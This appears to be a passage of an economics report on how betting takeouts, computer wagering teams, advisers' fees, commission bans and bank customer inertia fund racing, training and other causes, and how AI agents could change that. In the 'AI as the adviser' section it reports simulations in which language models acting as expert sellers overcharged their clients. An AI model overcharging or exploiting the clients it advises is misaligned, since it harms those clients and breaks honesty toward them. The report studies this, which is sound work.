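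*Parallax and Tax* explains how a track can profit from this. In its simplest example, a race has two horses and the takeout is 20 per cent. The favourite has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but the track announces 50 per cent. Casual bettors believe the announcement and split their money evenly. A dollar bet on the favourite then returns 96 cents on average, and a dollar bet on the longshot returns 64 cents.

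Informed bettors see that the favourite is underpriced, but a dollar bet on it still returns only 96 cents on average. The track therefore offers them a rebate, a refund of part of the takeout on every dollar they bet. The researchers' formulas give 12.8 cents per dollar as the most profitable rebate for the track. Informed bettors then add $11.24 for every $100 from casual bettors, all of it on the favourite. Their bets lower the favourite's return to 87.2 cents, so with the rebate they just break even.

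The longshot's return rises to 71.2 cents because the pool has grown. With half their money on each horse, casual bettors get back $79.19 of their $100, instead of the $80 they would have got if the track had told the truth. The missing 81 cents goes to the track as the informed bettors' net fee. The informed bettors' money moves the odds, and competition among them passes the profit to the track.

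Green and colleagues estimate that this process adds as much as 25 per cent to the income from casual bettors at tracks with the most misleading morning lines, and almost nothing at tracks with accurate ones. The income figures are the least reliable part of the work. Giving the informed bettors better information in the model raises their share of a track's gambling income from at most 20 per cent to between 31 and 68 per cent, depending on the track. The model's predictions of returns are more reliable. They missed the observed return on win bets by an average of 3.8 cents, compared with 7.0 cents for a model in which bettors overrate small chances and 9.2 cents for one in which they enjoy risk.

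This doesn't prove that tracks mislead bettors on purpose. Some oddsmakers follow an unwritten rule against quoting more than 30-1, and one said he avoided extreme odds for fear of large errors. The bias can also arise without a misleading morning line. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, found that bettors' misjudgement of probabilities explained their choices across several kinds of bet better than a taste for risk did. The bias also appears on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events that has no track oddsmaker. Low-priced contracts there lose heavily, according to a 2026 paper listed in Whelan's *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*. In Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, however, tracks publish ratings instead of morning odds, and earlier studies found no bias in the pools. Misleading odds probably enlarge a tendency that many bettors already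 have.

### Teams that bet by computer

The model's informed bettors exist in practice as computer-assisted wagering teams, which use software to estimate each horse's chance of winning, compare it with the pool's odds and place large numbers of bets automatically. The practice is much older than today's AI. Bill Benter, whose algorithm won nearly $1 billion from racing pools, started in the 1980s, so racing already shows what happens when some customers have far better software than the rest.

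These teams supply 20 to 30 per cent of the money bet on American racing, according to *State of the Industry*, an opinion piece in the trade paper Thoroughbred Daily News. Total betting on thoroughbreds fell 2.1 per cent in 2025 to $11.03 billion, according to data from Equibase reported by the Illinois Racing Board. The teams' share is therefore about $2.2 billion to $3.3 billion.

Most of it passes through a few platforms that track owners control. The largest in California is Elite Turf Club. 1/ST Racing, which owns Santa Anita Park, holds 80 per cent of Elite, and the New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs New York's main thoroughbred tracks, holds the other 20 per cent. Elite told California's regulator in *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024) that it has 12 to 20 customers at any time and expects each to bet at least $20 million a year.

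The letter also shows how the teams affect other bettors. Suppose the teams bet $20,000 and ordinary bettors $80,000, and a 20 per cent takeout leaves $80,000 to pay out. If both groups did equally well, each would lose 20 per cent of its money. But the teams win back 90 per cent of theirs, or $18,000, which leaves $62,000 for ordinary bettors, who lose 22.5 per cent. The teams still lose $2,000 on their bets, so a rebate of more than 10 cents for each dollar bet gives them a profit.

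Elite, which has an obvious interest in the matter, argues from this sum that some bettors will always win at others' expense and that banning its customers would only enrich the next-best players. That is partly right, but the next-best players might be less accurate, and without rebates they would have less reason to bet so much.

Purses at Santa Anita and Del Mar get only about 4 cents of every dollar bet by computer. The rebate makes it much easier for the computer teams to profit. In a race at Charles Town in West Virginia, where the takeout was 17.25 per cent, Green and colleagues' model gives a best rebate of 11 cents per dollar bet. With that rebate, a bettor makes money on average on any horse whose true chance of winning is about 8 per cent higher than its share of the pool implies, compared with 21 per cent without it.

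The teams' timing makes them more visible. The pool's odds keep changing until betting closes, so a team that bets last can best predict the price it will get. TrueNicks' *Del Mar to Close Win Pool to CAW* (2025) reports that late money cut the odds on Nanci Griffith, a winner at Del Mar on 26 July 2025, from 18-1 to 6-1. Someone who had bet $10 expecting a $180 profit made about $60. In a sample of Santa Anita win pools, computer teams supplied 17 per cent of all the money and 43 per cent of what arrived in the last minute. Ordinary customers, who can now bet late from their phones, supplied the rest of the last-minute money, so the teams do not cause every swing.

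Some casual bettors have left. In the lawsuit described below, one man says he used to bet $1,700 to almost $1,900 a week and has cut back sharply because of the computer teams, and another says he stopped betting on racing altogether. People suing for damages have a reason to say so, and sports betting could explain much of the loss instead. Americans legally bet $167 billion on sports in 2025, about 15 times as much as on thoroughbred racing. The 2026 Kentucky Derby drew a record 24.4 million viewers on NBC, but betting on the race fell from $234 million to $225 million. Computer teams can hardly explain why betting fell while the audience set a record, since most viewers would never have heard of them.

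If casual bettors do leave, the teams lose the people whose mistakes they profit from. *State of the Industry* describes a spiral in which a smaller pool offers fewer profitable bets, the models bet less, and the pool shrinks again. This fits the argument in *Parallax and Tax*, although nobody has shown how fast the spiral runs.

### New York slows the computers down

NYRA has tested whether a track can limit the teams without losing the money. In 2021 it barred them from its win pool, for bets on which horse finishes first, during the last two minutes before a race. Since February 2026 they have also had to stop high-speed betting in its other pools at one minute to post, the scheduled start. *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026) defines high speed as more than six bets a second. In practice, ordinary bettors get about three minutes without high-speed competition,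 because the clock shows one minute from 1:59 before post and horses then take time to load, according to TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* (2026).

An index of late changes in each horse's odds in the exacta pools fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 between February and May. The computer betting teams' share of NYRA's betting dropped from 20–22 per cent to 12–13 per cent, mostly because two of about 20 teams left. Total betting fell 23.9 per cent in the first quarter, but NYRA had cancelled nine days' racing because of weather, and the decline in computer betting accounted for only five percentage points of the fall, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026).

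Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* reports that total betting fell 3.4 per cent from 11 February to 28 May, but this can't be right given its other figures. Computer betting, about 21 per cent of the total, fell 48.4 per cent, which alone would lower the total by about 10 per cent. Other betting fell 2.6 per cent, which would lower it by about another two percentage points. The total therefore probably fell by about 12 per cent. NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, acknowledged an initial loss of revenue.

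NYRA's summer meeting at Saratoga took a record $905.4 million in bets, 3.5 per cent more than in the comparable period of 2025, according to Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026). At the meeting's halfway point, computer betting had fallen from $96.3 million to $68.4 million, while ordinary betting had risen from $382.6 million to $408.7 million. The $26.1 million rise nearly offset the $27.9 million fall.

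Past the Wire, which a professional bettor runs, asks whether the rise is partly relabelling. NYRA identifies computer betting by its speed, and some teams keep betting at six bets a second after the cutoff. If NYRA counts those bets as ordinary, much of the rise could be the same money counted in a different category. Even then, racing would have kept the money and casual bettors would have seen steadier odds. Saratoga is also New York's most popular meeting of the year, so the result may not hold on a quiet weekday at Aqueduct.

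A court may yet force other tracks to address the question. In *First Amended Complaint* (2026), seven bettors accuse Churchill Downs, NYRA, the Stronach Group, Elite and other companies of rigging the pools for a privileged group, in violation of federal racketeering law and state consumer law. They rely partly on Elite's own estimate that its customers raise ordinary bettors' effective takeout by 2.5 percentage points. Elite and the betting-technology company AmTote have called the claims meritless. In September 2026 the defendants asked a federal judge in New York to dismiss the case, arguing that the bettors can't show that the system caused them identifiable losses (Conneller, 2026, *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight 'Rigged' Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit*). The argument has some force, because a higher average loss for ordinary bettors doesn't show which of them would have won more. But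 nobody disputes that rebates and faster betting exist, so the case may depend on whether the tracks told ordinary customers enough about them.

### What better AI would change

AI can affect these two funding systems in different ways. British bookmakers compete on price, so an agent that compared all of them could reduce the margin directly. In the example that opened this section, moving from 3.2-1 to 3.6-1 cuts the average loss on a £10 bet from £1.60 to 80p and the levy from 16p to 8p. Because the levy is 10 per cent of bettors' losses, it falls in proportion to them, and bettors would have to stake twice as much to make up the difference.

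Bookmakers take the other side of each bet, so they lose money to customers who regularly get good odds. Unlike American pools, they can protect themselves by capping those customers' stakes at a few pounds or closing their accounts. An AI agent that always found the best odds would soon look like such a customer, and bookmakers could restrict it much as shops can block shopping agents. The agent could still find the best odds easily but could not bet much at them. Bookmakers can also use better models to correct their own mistakes sooner, which leaves fewer bargains for an agent to find. The margin then comes mainly from people who bet with one firm out of habit.

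A track that runs a betting pool wants informed bettors and charges them. If casual bettors had better software, the track would earn less extra income from misleading odds, but in Green and colleagues' model a track with fully informed customers still collects its ordinary takeout. An honest agent would also have to tell its owner that almost every bet on the card loses money on average. Some people would then stop betting, but others already know that they lose and go for the fun.

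Good predictions seem relatively easy to make. Green and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the morning lines and past results, and it gave the eventual winner an average chance of 21.5 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the morning line. Adding public facts such as the weather and the length of the race raised this to 26.9 per cent. Someone with an AI coding assistant could build something similar in an afternoon. The teams' remaining advantages are their rebates and fast connections, and tracks decide who gets those. If AI makes modelling easy for everyone, the tracks' rules on access will largely determine whether casual bettors gain or leave.

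### Casino money behind American purses

American purses no longer depend on betting alone. *State of the Industry* puts purses at about 7.9 per cent of betting in 2001. At that ratio, the $11.03 billion bet in 2025 would support about $870 million in purses, but tracks paid $1.38 billion. The other $510 million or so, 37 per cent of purses, comes mostly from slot machines and similar terminals, many of them at racetracks. The article's own figure is 32 per cent because it uses a higher betting total. Both percentages are inferred from the 2001 ratio rather than from records of casino payments. The true share may be higher, because some tracks already had slot machines in 2001.

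The casino share also comes out of gamblers' losses, but AI agents can do little to find better odds on a slot machine, so this money is safer from AI than the takeout is. It depends on legislators, though. In New York, a dispute between the casino Resorts World NYC and regulators threatened racing's subsidies. In June 2026 the state passed a law that protects them for one year but leaves the dispute unresolved (Dawson, 2026, *New York passes one-year fix to shield horse racing subsidies*). Every renewal gives other claimants, such as schools, a chance to ask for the money.

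Other states use historical horse racing machines, which look like slot machines but take their results from races run long ago. Tracks argue that these are a form of pari-mutuel betting and so legal where casinos are not. Davy's *The Changing Rules of Pari-Mutuel* (2026) lists Kentucky, Minnesota, Louisiana and California among the states where courts, attorneys general or legislators have considered this question. ReadWrite's *Historic Horse Racing Machines* (2026) reports that Massachusetts lawmakers were negotiating over the machines in October 2026, and that the machines would compete with the state's existing casinos.

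Casino money also changes the racing it pays for. Where the law ties this money to the number of race days, as in Pennsylvania, tracks plan their calendars around slot revenue. California doesn't allow extra gaming at its racetracks, so Santa Anita and Del Mar depend more on the betting pools than tracks elsewhere do, and they are less free to turn away computer betting teams.

### Legal monopolies on betting

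France and Hong Kong avoid much of this by restricting who may take bets. In France the racing associations own the PMU, which has a monopoly on pooled off-course bets placed in shops and cafés, and its surplus goes back to racing. Licensed competitors may take racing bets online, but only through pools. The Hong Kong Jockey Club is the territory's only legal operator of racing bets. It runs the races and the pools, pays a betting duty to the government and gives much of its surplus to charity.

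A betting monopoly protects the margin because an agent that compares legal prices finds only one. It does not protect casual bettors from better-informed ones, and Benter made his fortune in Hong Kong's monopoly pools. Bettors can also turn to illegal or offshore bookmakers, which have more room to offer better odds when the official cut is larger. An AI agent that doesn't exclude such bookmakers could help a bettor find one faster. A monopoly would also be hard to introduce in Britain now, because the government would have to close or buy out hundreds of existing bookmakers.

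### Gambling harm and who pays

The levy and the takeout grow with the amount people lose. A customer who loses a month's rent on British racing contributes more to prize money than a hundred people who each lose a pound, so a rule that prevents the larger loss also cuts racing's income. Racing's leaders may sincerely support protection for vulnerable bettors, but this funding gives them a reason to prefer weaker rules.

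To win back casual bettors, *State of the Industry* openly recommends a national timetable with a race every couple of minutes, one-tap betting, and the quick rewards that sportsbooks use to form habits. These changes might well rescue the betting pools, but they would also make racing more like the products that worry people who study gambling addiction.

The burden is uneven even among people without gambling problems. People who bet on 50-1 horses lose 47 cents of each dollar, while those who bet on even-money favourites lose 15, so the longshot bettors pay about three times as much towards the sport per dollar bet. Most prize money goes to racehorse owners, who are on average much richer than the people in a betting shop. A defender can reply that nobody has to bet, and that a lost stake buys some excitement, as a cinema ticket does. Green and colleagues largely accept that view of ordinary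 losses, while noting that addiction calls for different policies. They argue that regulators should target the extra losses caused by misleading odds, which bettors never agreed to pay.

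## What advisers' fees support besides advice

A client who pays a solicitor £1,500 to recover a rental deposit may get the deposit back and never learn whether a £150 letter would have been enough. Economists call such a service a credence good, because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after buying it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973. It covers car repairs and medicine as well as legal, tax and investment advice, where the person who diagnoses the problem usually also sells the remedy.

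### How a client can pay too much

In the simplest models, such as the one in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023), the client's problem is either minor or serious. The client can't tell which, and the treatment for a serious problem also cures a minor one. Suppose a solicitor's letter takes £100 of work and sells for £150, while a court claim takes £1,000 of work and sells for £1,500. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, who surveyed the field in 2006, distinguish overtreatment, which is doing unnecessary work, from overcharging, which is billing for work not done. A client who needs only the letter could meet either:

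| Invented case | Client pays | Cost of the work | Solicitor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, honestly billed | £150 | £100 | £50 |
| Unnecessary claim | £1,500 | £1,000 | £500 |
| Letter billed as a claim | £1,500 | £100 | £1,400 |

The client loses £1,350 in both bad cases, but overtreatment uses up £900 of that on unneeded work, leaving only £450 of extra profit to fund anything else. Overtreatment is therefore a wasteful way to fund an institution, even if the solicitor gives away all the extra profit. A dishonest solicitor can also combine the two by starting an unnecessary claim and then padding the hours.

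If clients can see which service they received, a solicitor can't send a letter and bill for a claim, but can still file a claim when a letter would have been enough. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that sellers have no financial incentive to do this when they earn the same profit on both services. For example, if a letter costs the solicitor £100 and a claim costs £1,000, a solicitor who charges £300 for the letter and £1,200 for the claim makes £200 on either.

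A second opinion also helps. *Doing Less for More* (2025) divides experts into honest ones, who recommend what the client needs, and opportunistic ones. Suppose half of all solicitors are honest and the rest always recommend a claim. A client who needs only a letter has a 50 per cent chance of bad advice from one solicitor, but if they consult three, the chance that all three recommend a claim is 12.5 per cent. Most people stop at one because each opinion takes time and money.

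### What the surplus pays for

Much of a professional's fee pays for scarce skill. Where fees exceed that, some of the surplus has paid for serving small clients below cost. That service is a private good, however much the clients need it.

Training is harder to classify. A law firm can refuse to train someone, and trainees take their skills to the next job, so training isn't strictly a public good. But other employers and future clients benefit without paying for it, so firms have reason to provide too little.

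Free legal work is mostly a private service as well. The American Bar Association asks lawyers to give at least 50 hours a year, and a lawyer who could have sold those hours at $400 gives up $20,000. Some of these cases set precedents, and a precedent is a public good, since every tenant in the same position can then rely on it. (In some places interest on clients' money also pays for legal aid.)

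Professional bodies that police standards come closest to a public good, because expelling a dishonest adviser protects even people who have never heard of the body. They are also cheap to run compared with training. Oxera's *Retail Distribution Review proposals* (2009) cites a Deloitte survey that put the median cost of belonging to British financial advisers' professional body at £35, and the median cost of courses and exams for a higher qualification at £2,100. Where a licence requires membership, the subscription works like a levy on each practitioner, so the income holds up until the number of practitioners falls, whereas a firm can stop serving small clients or taking trainees at any time.

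### Britain's ban on commission

In the past, British savers seldom paid investment advisers directly. The company whose pension or fund the adviser recommended paid the adviser a commission and recovered it through the product's charges. In a survey cited in Mondaq's *Bridging the advice gap*, 87 per cent of people who had bought through a bank adviser assumed the advice was free.

Commission also moved money from large investors to small ones. Suppose it was 3 per cent and each client cost £1,000 to advise. Someone investing £100,000 brought in £3,000, a surplus of £2,000. Someone investing £10,000 brought in £300, a loss of £700, so one large client covered the losses on nearly three small ones.

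The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, concluded that commission also led advisers to recommend the products that paid them most. Its Retail Distribution Review banned these payments from the end of 2012 and required advisers to agree their charges with clients. The review also raised the minimum qualification for advisers, which makes the effects of the ban harder to isolate.

Oxera, an economics consultancy that the regulator had hired, expected the cross-subsidy to survive at first, because 79 per cent of advisers planned to charge a percentage of the money invested, much as commission had done. It predicted that few customers would accept an hourly fee of £91.50, which would take 15 to 20 per cent of the smallest investments. In the longer run, it expected large investors to notice how much they were paying and move to flat fees, and small ones to lose independent advice.

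### What happened to fees

Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commission, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014). Sales of products that had paid high commission also declined. But advisers' own charges probably rose for at least some clients, and it was too early to tell whether this cancelled out the saving. Fedorova's *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year* cites research by the accountants Grant Thornton that put an advised investor's total yearly cost at 2.86 per cent just before the commission ban and 2.56 per cent some years later. On £50,000, that is a saving of £150 a year.

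Studies of narrower changes give firmer support to the case against commission. Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2019) found that British online investment platforms had favoured funds that paid them a larger share of commission. A ban on that sharing lowered costs and made the platforms' recommendations more informative. *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice* (Sokolinski, 2023) compares types of fund in Israel, where the government cut commissions by different amounts for each type in 2013. The cuts greatly reduced fund charges, and investors then put more money in.

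Competition between British advisers stayed weak. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found average charges of 2.4 per cent of the investment for initial advice and 0.8 per cent a year afterwards. More than 80 per cent of ongoing services charged one of three round prices, and those charging 1 per cent a year were not noticeably different from those charging 0.5 per cent. Most firms lost fewer than 5 per cent of their regular clients to rivals each year. Many clients didn't know what they paid and judged the advice by how their investments had performed. Disclosing the fee did little to help clients who couldn't judge the service.

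### Adviser numbers and the advice gap

The number of advisers fell sharply, but mostly before the ban began.

| End of year | All advisers | Bank and building society advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 40,566 | about 8,600 |
| 2012 | 31,132 | 4,810 |
| 2014 | 30,569 | 3,104 |
| 2019 | 36,401 | 2,928 |

The 2011 total is an estimate by the old regulator, reported by Private Banker International. The bank figure for that year is calculated from a 44 per cent fall reported by ICFP, a financial planners' institute. The FCA supplied the counts for 2012 and 2014. The last row comes from firms' regulatory returns and may not be strictly comparable with the others. The FCA's 2020 evaluation starts from a lower figure, about 35,000 advisers in 2012, which makes the initial fall much smaller.

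ICFP thought that the harder qualifications had caused much of the fall in 2012. That fits survey evidence in Oxera's report, in which the advisers who refused to requalify were 53 on average and more than a tenth of all advisers planned to leave the industry or retire early. Before the ban, a UK parliamentary committee warned in *Retail Distribution Review* that many independent advisers would leave and savers would have less choice. The number of independent advisers mostly recovered, but the banks' advisers did not come back.

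Consultants the FCA hired for its 2014 review found that bank advisers had been good at prompting people to invest who would not otherwise have thought of it. The consultants doubted that the ban was the main reason the banks left, since the banks also had wider strategic reasons.

The share of people taking financial advice seems to have dropped when the ban began and later recovered a little, but no survey measured it the same way throughout. A survey by ComPeer and JGFR, reported by Private Banker International, found that 29 per cent of the public took professional financial advice in 2012 and 23 per cent in 2013. The FCA's survey, which uses a narrower definition, found that 6 per cent of adults took advice in 2017 and 8 per cent in 2020.

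The 2014 review found little evidence that advisers were turning people away, and most still had room for new clients. By 2019, 40 per cent of firms had a formal minimum investment for new customers. Taking on a client cost about £1,000, mostly for gathering information by hand. At a fee of 2.4 per cent, a client with £250,000 brings in £6,000, which leaves £5,000 after that cost. Ten clients with £25,000 each also bring in £6,000, but cost £10,000 to take on. Most firms still charged a percentage, so large clients had not forced them into flat fees, as Oxera had expected they would. Firms could keep the surplus from large clients and decline the small ones, which lowers s, the share passed on, in the funding identity.

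People who go without advice may lose more than they save in fees. In the FCA's illustration, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. Deducting Grant Thornton's 2.56 per cent a year from the invested sum would still leave about £16,900. Cash could have done better than investments over another decade, and two-thirds of the people who might have needed advice said they didn't need it. Still, some savers may have been better off with an overpriced product from a bank's salesman than with no product at all.

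### Targeted support

The FCA's replacement, called targeted support, began on 6 April 2026. The FCA says it lets banks, pension providers and other authorised firms make suggestions designed for a group of customers with something in common, without examining each person's finances. A pension company could, for example, tell all its 60-year-old customers who are withdrawing money quickly that their savings would probably last longer if they withdrew more slowly. This avoids most of the £1,000 cost of taking on a client.

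The FCA estimates in *PS25/22* that the existing market underserves about 23 million people. Baxter, in *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026*, reported an estimate that at least 18 million would use targeted support within ten years. Firms have joined more slowly than those estimates would suggest, as predicted by commentators quoted in Panayi's *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* (2026). Seven firms had applied by March and 13 by July, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026).

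Barclays received permission for targeted support in September and is starting with new investors, in what it calls a "carefully controlled rollout" (Professional Adviser, *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation*, 2026). The bank has a commercial reason to take part, since it estimates that 15 million adults hold more than £610 billion in cash that they could invest. If a bank gives its suggestions without a separate fee, it has to recover the cost from its products, so investors again pay for advice through product charges. Unlike under commission, though, the bank can't conceal a payment from an outside fund company for making the suggestion.

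In December 2026 the FCA also made it easier to sell advice on a single question and to offer cheaper levels of ongoing service (*PS26/27*, 2026). It expects this to help hundreds of thousands of people, far fewer than it hopes to reach with targeted support. Firms welcomed the change cautiously (Sebastian, *FCA plans for limited scope advice cautiously welcomed by industry*, 2026). Some had tried simplified advice before 2020 and dropped it because few customers came.

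### Training paid for by routine work

Professional firms also use their income to train juniors. The economist Gary Becker concluded that firms won't pay to teach general skills, because rivals can hire away the people they train. Professional firms get around this by having juniors earn money while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. Clients have accepted this partly because they can't tell how much of the review needed a lawyer. An AI system that does the same review in minutes gives them a comparison.

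The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have modelled what happens to training next. In their model, the trainee has no money for lessons and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the trainee works for the expert in return, and the expert has reason to spread the lessons out.

In a simplified version, a trainee works unpaid, can leave at any time to earn the full value of what they know, and values a dollar next year at 82 cents today (a discount rate of 20 per cent). To keep the trainee, the expert must hold back enough knowledge to make graduation worth waiting for. The trainee can therefore produce at most 82 per cent of a graduate's output one year before graduation, and at most 37 per cent five years before.

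Longer training therefore gives the expert more years of free work but a less useful beginner. If a graduate produces one unit a year, T years of training at discount rate r are worth T × e^(−rT) to the expert today, where e is about 2.718. This value is greatest when T = 1/r, which is five years here. The beginner then starts out producing 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of a graduate's output.

AI changes the result once it can do the work of such a beginner. The expert then has to teach enough on the first day to put the trainee ahead of the machine, which leaves less to sell later. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, call the key quantity the expertise leverage ratio. In the current version of the paper it is a graduate's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Above e, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e,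 it gets shorter and may collapse. The simplified version gives these results:

| Invented case | Graduate's yearly output | Output needed to beat AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does simple tasks | $200,000 | $40,000 | 5.0 | 5 years | $368,000 |
| AI does most junior work | $200,000 | $120,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | $306,000 |
| AI nearly matches a graduate | $200,000 | $190,000 | 1.05 | 3 months | $49,000 |
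| AI also doubles a graduate's output | $400,000 | $120,000 | 3.3 | 5 years | $736,000 |

In the last row, AI does as much junior work as in the second, but the expert gains because a trainee who will be worth $400,000 a year will accept more years of low pay. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that "it's a race between the two" effects.

The simplified version leaves out the time the expert spends teaching, and including it could make the second case a loss. It also leaves out other ways of paying for training. A firm could ask trainees to repay part of the cost if they leave early, or a government could lend them the money, as many already do for university fees. Either would preserve some training after the routine work had gone.

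A smaller graduate intake at a law, accounting or consulting firm could mean that AI has taken the junior work, but firms also hire fewer graduates when business is slow. Under the model, if AI were the cause, firms should also want beginners who already know more and promote them sooner.

British financial advice shows no shortage of trainees so far. The number of advisers in their thirties rose 12 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to an FCA survey of firms, and large firms have set up training academies. But most firms had not yet used AI in their advice. Fourteen per cent of small firms and 52 per cent of large ones said they would. If a firm opened its academy before adopting AI, that is little evidence of whether it will keep the academy afterwards.

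### AI as the adviser

About 26 per cent of British adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and one in five are open to letting AI make decisions for them, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills 2026), a review for the FCA. Interest is strongest in debt, pensions and investments, where people find choices hardest. Few of those asked knew that the formal routes to compensation won't apply if a general-purpose tool gives bad advice.

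The fair comparison is with the advice professionals actually give, which is sometimes poor. The FCA's 2020 evaluation describes checks on advice to people considering giving up a guaranteed workplace pension. In 2018 the advice was suitable in 60 per cent of the files checked and unsuitable in 17 per cent. Inspectors had chosen firms that worried them, so the average adviser probably did better.

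An AI system that gives sound advice may still serve the seller. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulations in which language models played both the experts and the clients in a credence-goods market. When a rule required experts to solve the client's problem, every client bought. The experts mostly set their price near 8, the monopoly level, when competition should have lowered it to 5. They always overcharged unless the researchers gave them a dislike of unequal outcomes. Even experts told to maximise everyone's total gain overcharged, since overcharging only moves money from client to expert. Clients were still better off buying than not buying.

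In the experiment, no client shows the diagnosis to a second AI system before paying. In the earlier example, a client who needed only a letter could get three opinions for almost nothing, and the chance of hearing only bad advice would fall from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent if the opinions were independent. But three assistants built on the same model may repeat the same mistake, and an assistant whose owner takes money from fund companies would bring back the bias that Britain's ban was meant to remove.

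AI also threatens hourly billing, which many firms use. If a contract review takes ten hours at $500 an hour, the client pays $5,000. If AI cuts the review to one hour, a firm that bills by the hour earns $500, while one that quotes a fixed price can still ask for $5,000 and keep the saving until the client finds a cheaper quote.

### Why fees may hold up

Cheaper technology has not so far cut the price of British financial advice. One firm told the FCA that software could reduce the preparation for a client's regular review from six hours to 45 minutes. For an adviser with the typical 150 clients, each reviewed once a year, that would save nearly 800 hours a year. Yet a typical client in the 2025 survey brought in £2,000 a year on £250,000 of assets, or 0.8 per cent, the same as the average ongoing charge in the 2020 evaluation. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they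 give no sign of a fall.

Clients also pay to have someone they can hold responsible. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions a chatbot had invented. Someone who relies on a chatbot without a lawyer has nobody to fine or sue. Licensing rules reserve some work, such as representing a client in court, for qualified people. Trust matters as well. In one FCA survey, 63 per cent of people who had taken advice said they were very likely to use the same adviser again.

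If AI cuts the cost of advice, firms might no longer need to overcharge large investors to subsidise small ones. At a 2.4 per cent charge, a firm recovers its £1,000 cost of taking on a client from anyone with about £42,000 to invest. If AI cut that cost to £200, about £8,300 would be enough, and firms would find it worthwhile to serve people they now turn away. Mills also recommends a public-interest AI service to help people understand their finances, which would need its own funding but could reach people with nothing to invest. Free legal work and training would gain nothing from cheaper advice and could lose the surplus that pays for them.

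American estate agents' commissions show that a fee can survive a direct challenge. Sellers had long paid both their own agent and the buyer's, and some sued, arguing that the industry's rules kept commissions high. In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, agreed to pay $418 million and change its rules. From that August, agents could no longer advertise the buyer's agent's commission in the shared listing databases, and buyers had to sign an agreement stating the fee before touring a home. According to Redfin, a property company, the buyer's agent's commission averaged about 2.4 per cent of the sale price both just after the change and a year later.

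A 2.4% commission for the buyer's agent is $9,600 on a $400,000 house. Sellers usually continued to pay it out of the proceeds, so buyers had little reason to bargain, much as British savers didn't bargain over a percentage that came out of their pension. The commission also pays for agents' time with people who never buy. If an agent shows homes to ten families and six buy, the commissions from those six cover the time spent with the other four. If those six used an AI agent to search and negotiate, and paid someone a small fee to unlock the door, the other four would probably have to pay for their viewings too.

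## Customer inertia, idle money and the causes they fund

Banks and insurers earn much of their profit from customers who leave money idle or don't switch provider. Most British banks charge no monthly fee for a current account. They recover the cost by paying little or no interest on the balance and by charging for overdrafts. Suppose an account costs £60 a year to run and the bank earns 4 per cent on the balance. A customer who keeps an average of £3,000 in the account without interest brings in £120 a year, while one who keeps £200 brings in £8. The first customer's balance covers the cost of both accounts.

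### Why competition doesn't end the subsidy

Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a rival bank often can't win over customers who overpay. Some customers foresee hidden charges, such as the price of ink for a cheap printer, and others don't.

To apply the argument to banking, suppose that half of a bank's customers run up £100 a year in overdraft charges they didn't expect. The other half avoid the charges by moving money in time, which takes £5 worth of effort a year. The charges bring in an average of £50 per customer, so competition pushes the yearly fee for an account that costs £60 to provide down to £10. Informed customers pay £10 and spend £5 worth of effort, for a total of £15, while uninformed ones pay £110.

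A rival could offer an honest account for £60 with no overdraft charges. Informed customers would refuse it because they already get the same service for £15. Uninformed customers would refuse it too, since they think they are paying £10. If the rival paid to explain the charges, these customers would learn to avoid them and stay where they were for £15. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

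An AI agent could get round this problem, because its maker doesn't have to win the customer's bank account to be paid. But the subsidy would then shrink for everyone who relied on it:

| Invented case: share of customers who avoid the charges | Yearly fee | Uninformed customer pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £10 | £110 |
| 70% | £30 | £130 |
| 90% | £50 | £150 |
| 100% | £60 | nobody left |

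As AI agents spread, customers without them pay more, because fewer of them are left to share the cost of keeping the account fee low. Careful customers on low incomes who never paid an overdraft charge also lose a nearly free account.

Something similar happened to overdrafts when the FCA banned fixed overdraft fees in April 2020. Most large banks responded by setting their overdraft interest rates at about 40 per cent, far above what many had charged before.

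### Britain's ban on higher renewal prices

Home and motor insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and then raise them at each renewal, because many people let their policies roll over. The FCA found that 6 million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk.

Since January 2022 insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would get through the same sales channel. Suppose a policy costs an insurer £250 a year to provide, and half its policies each year go to new customers. Before the rule it charged new customers £200 and renewing ones £300, and afterwards it charges everyone £250. Over five years, everyone now pays £1,250, compared with £1,400 before for a customer who stayed with the insurer and £1,000 for one who switched every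 year.

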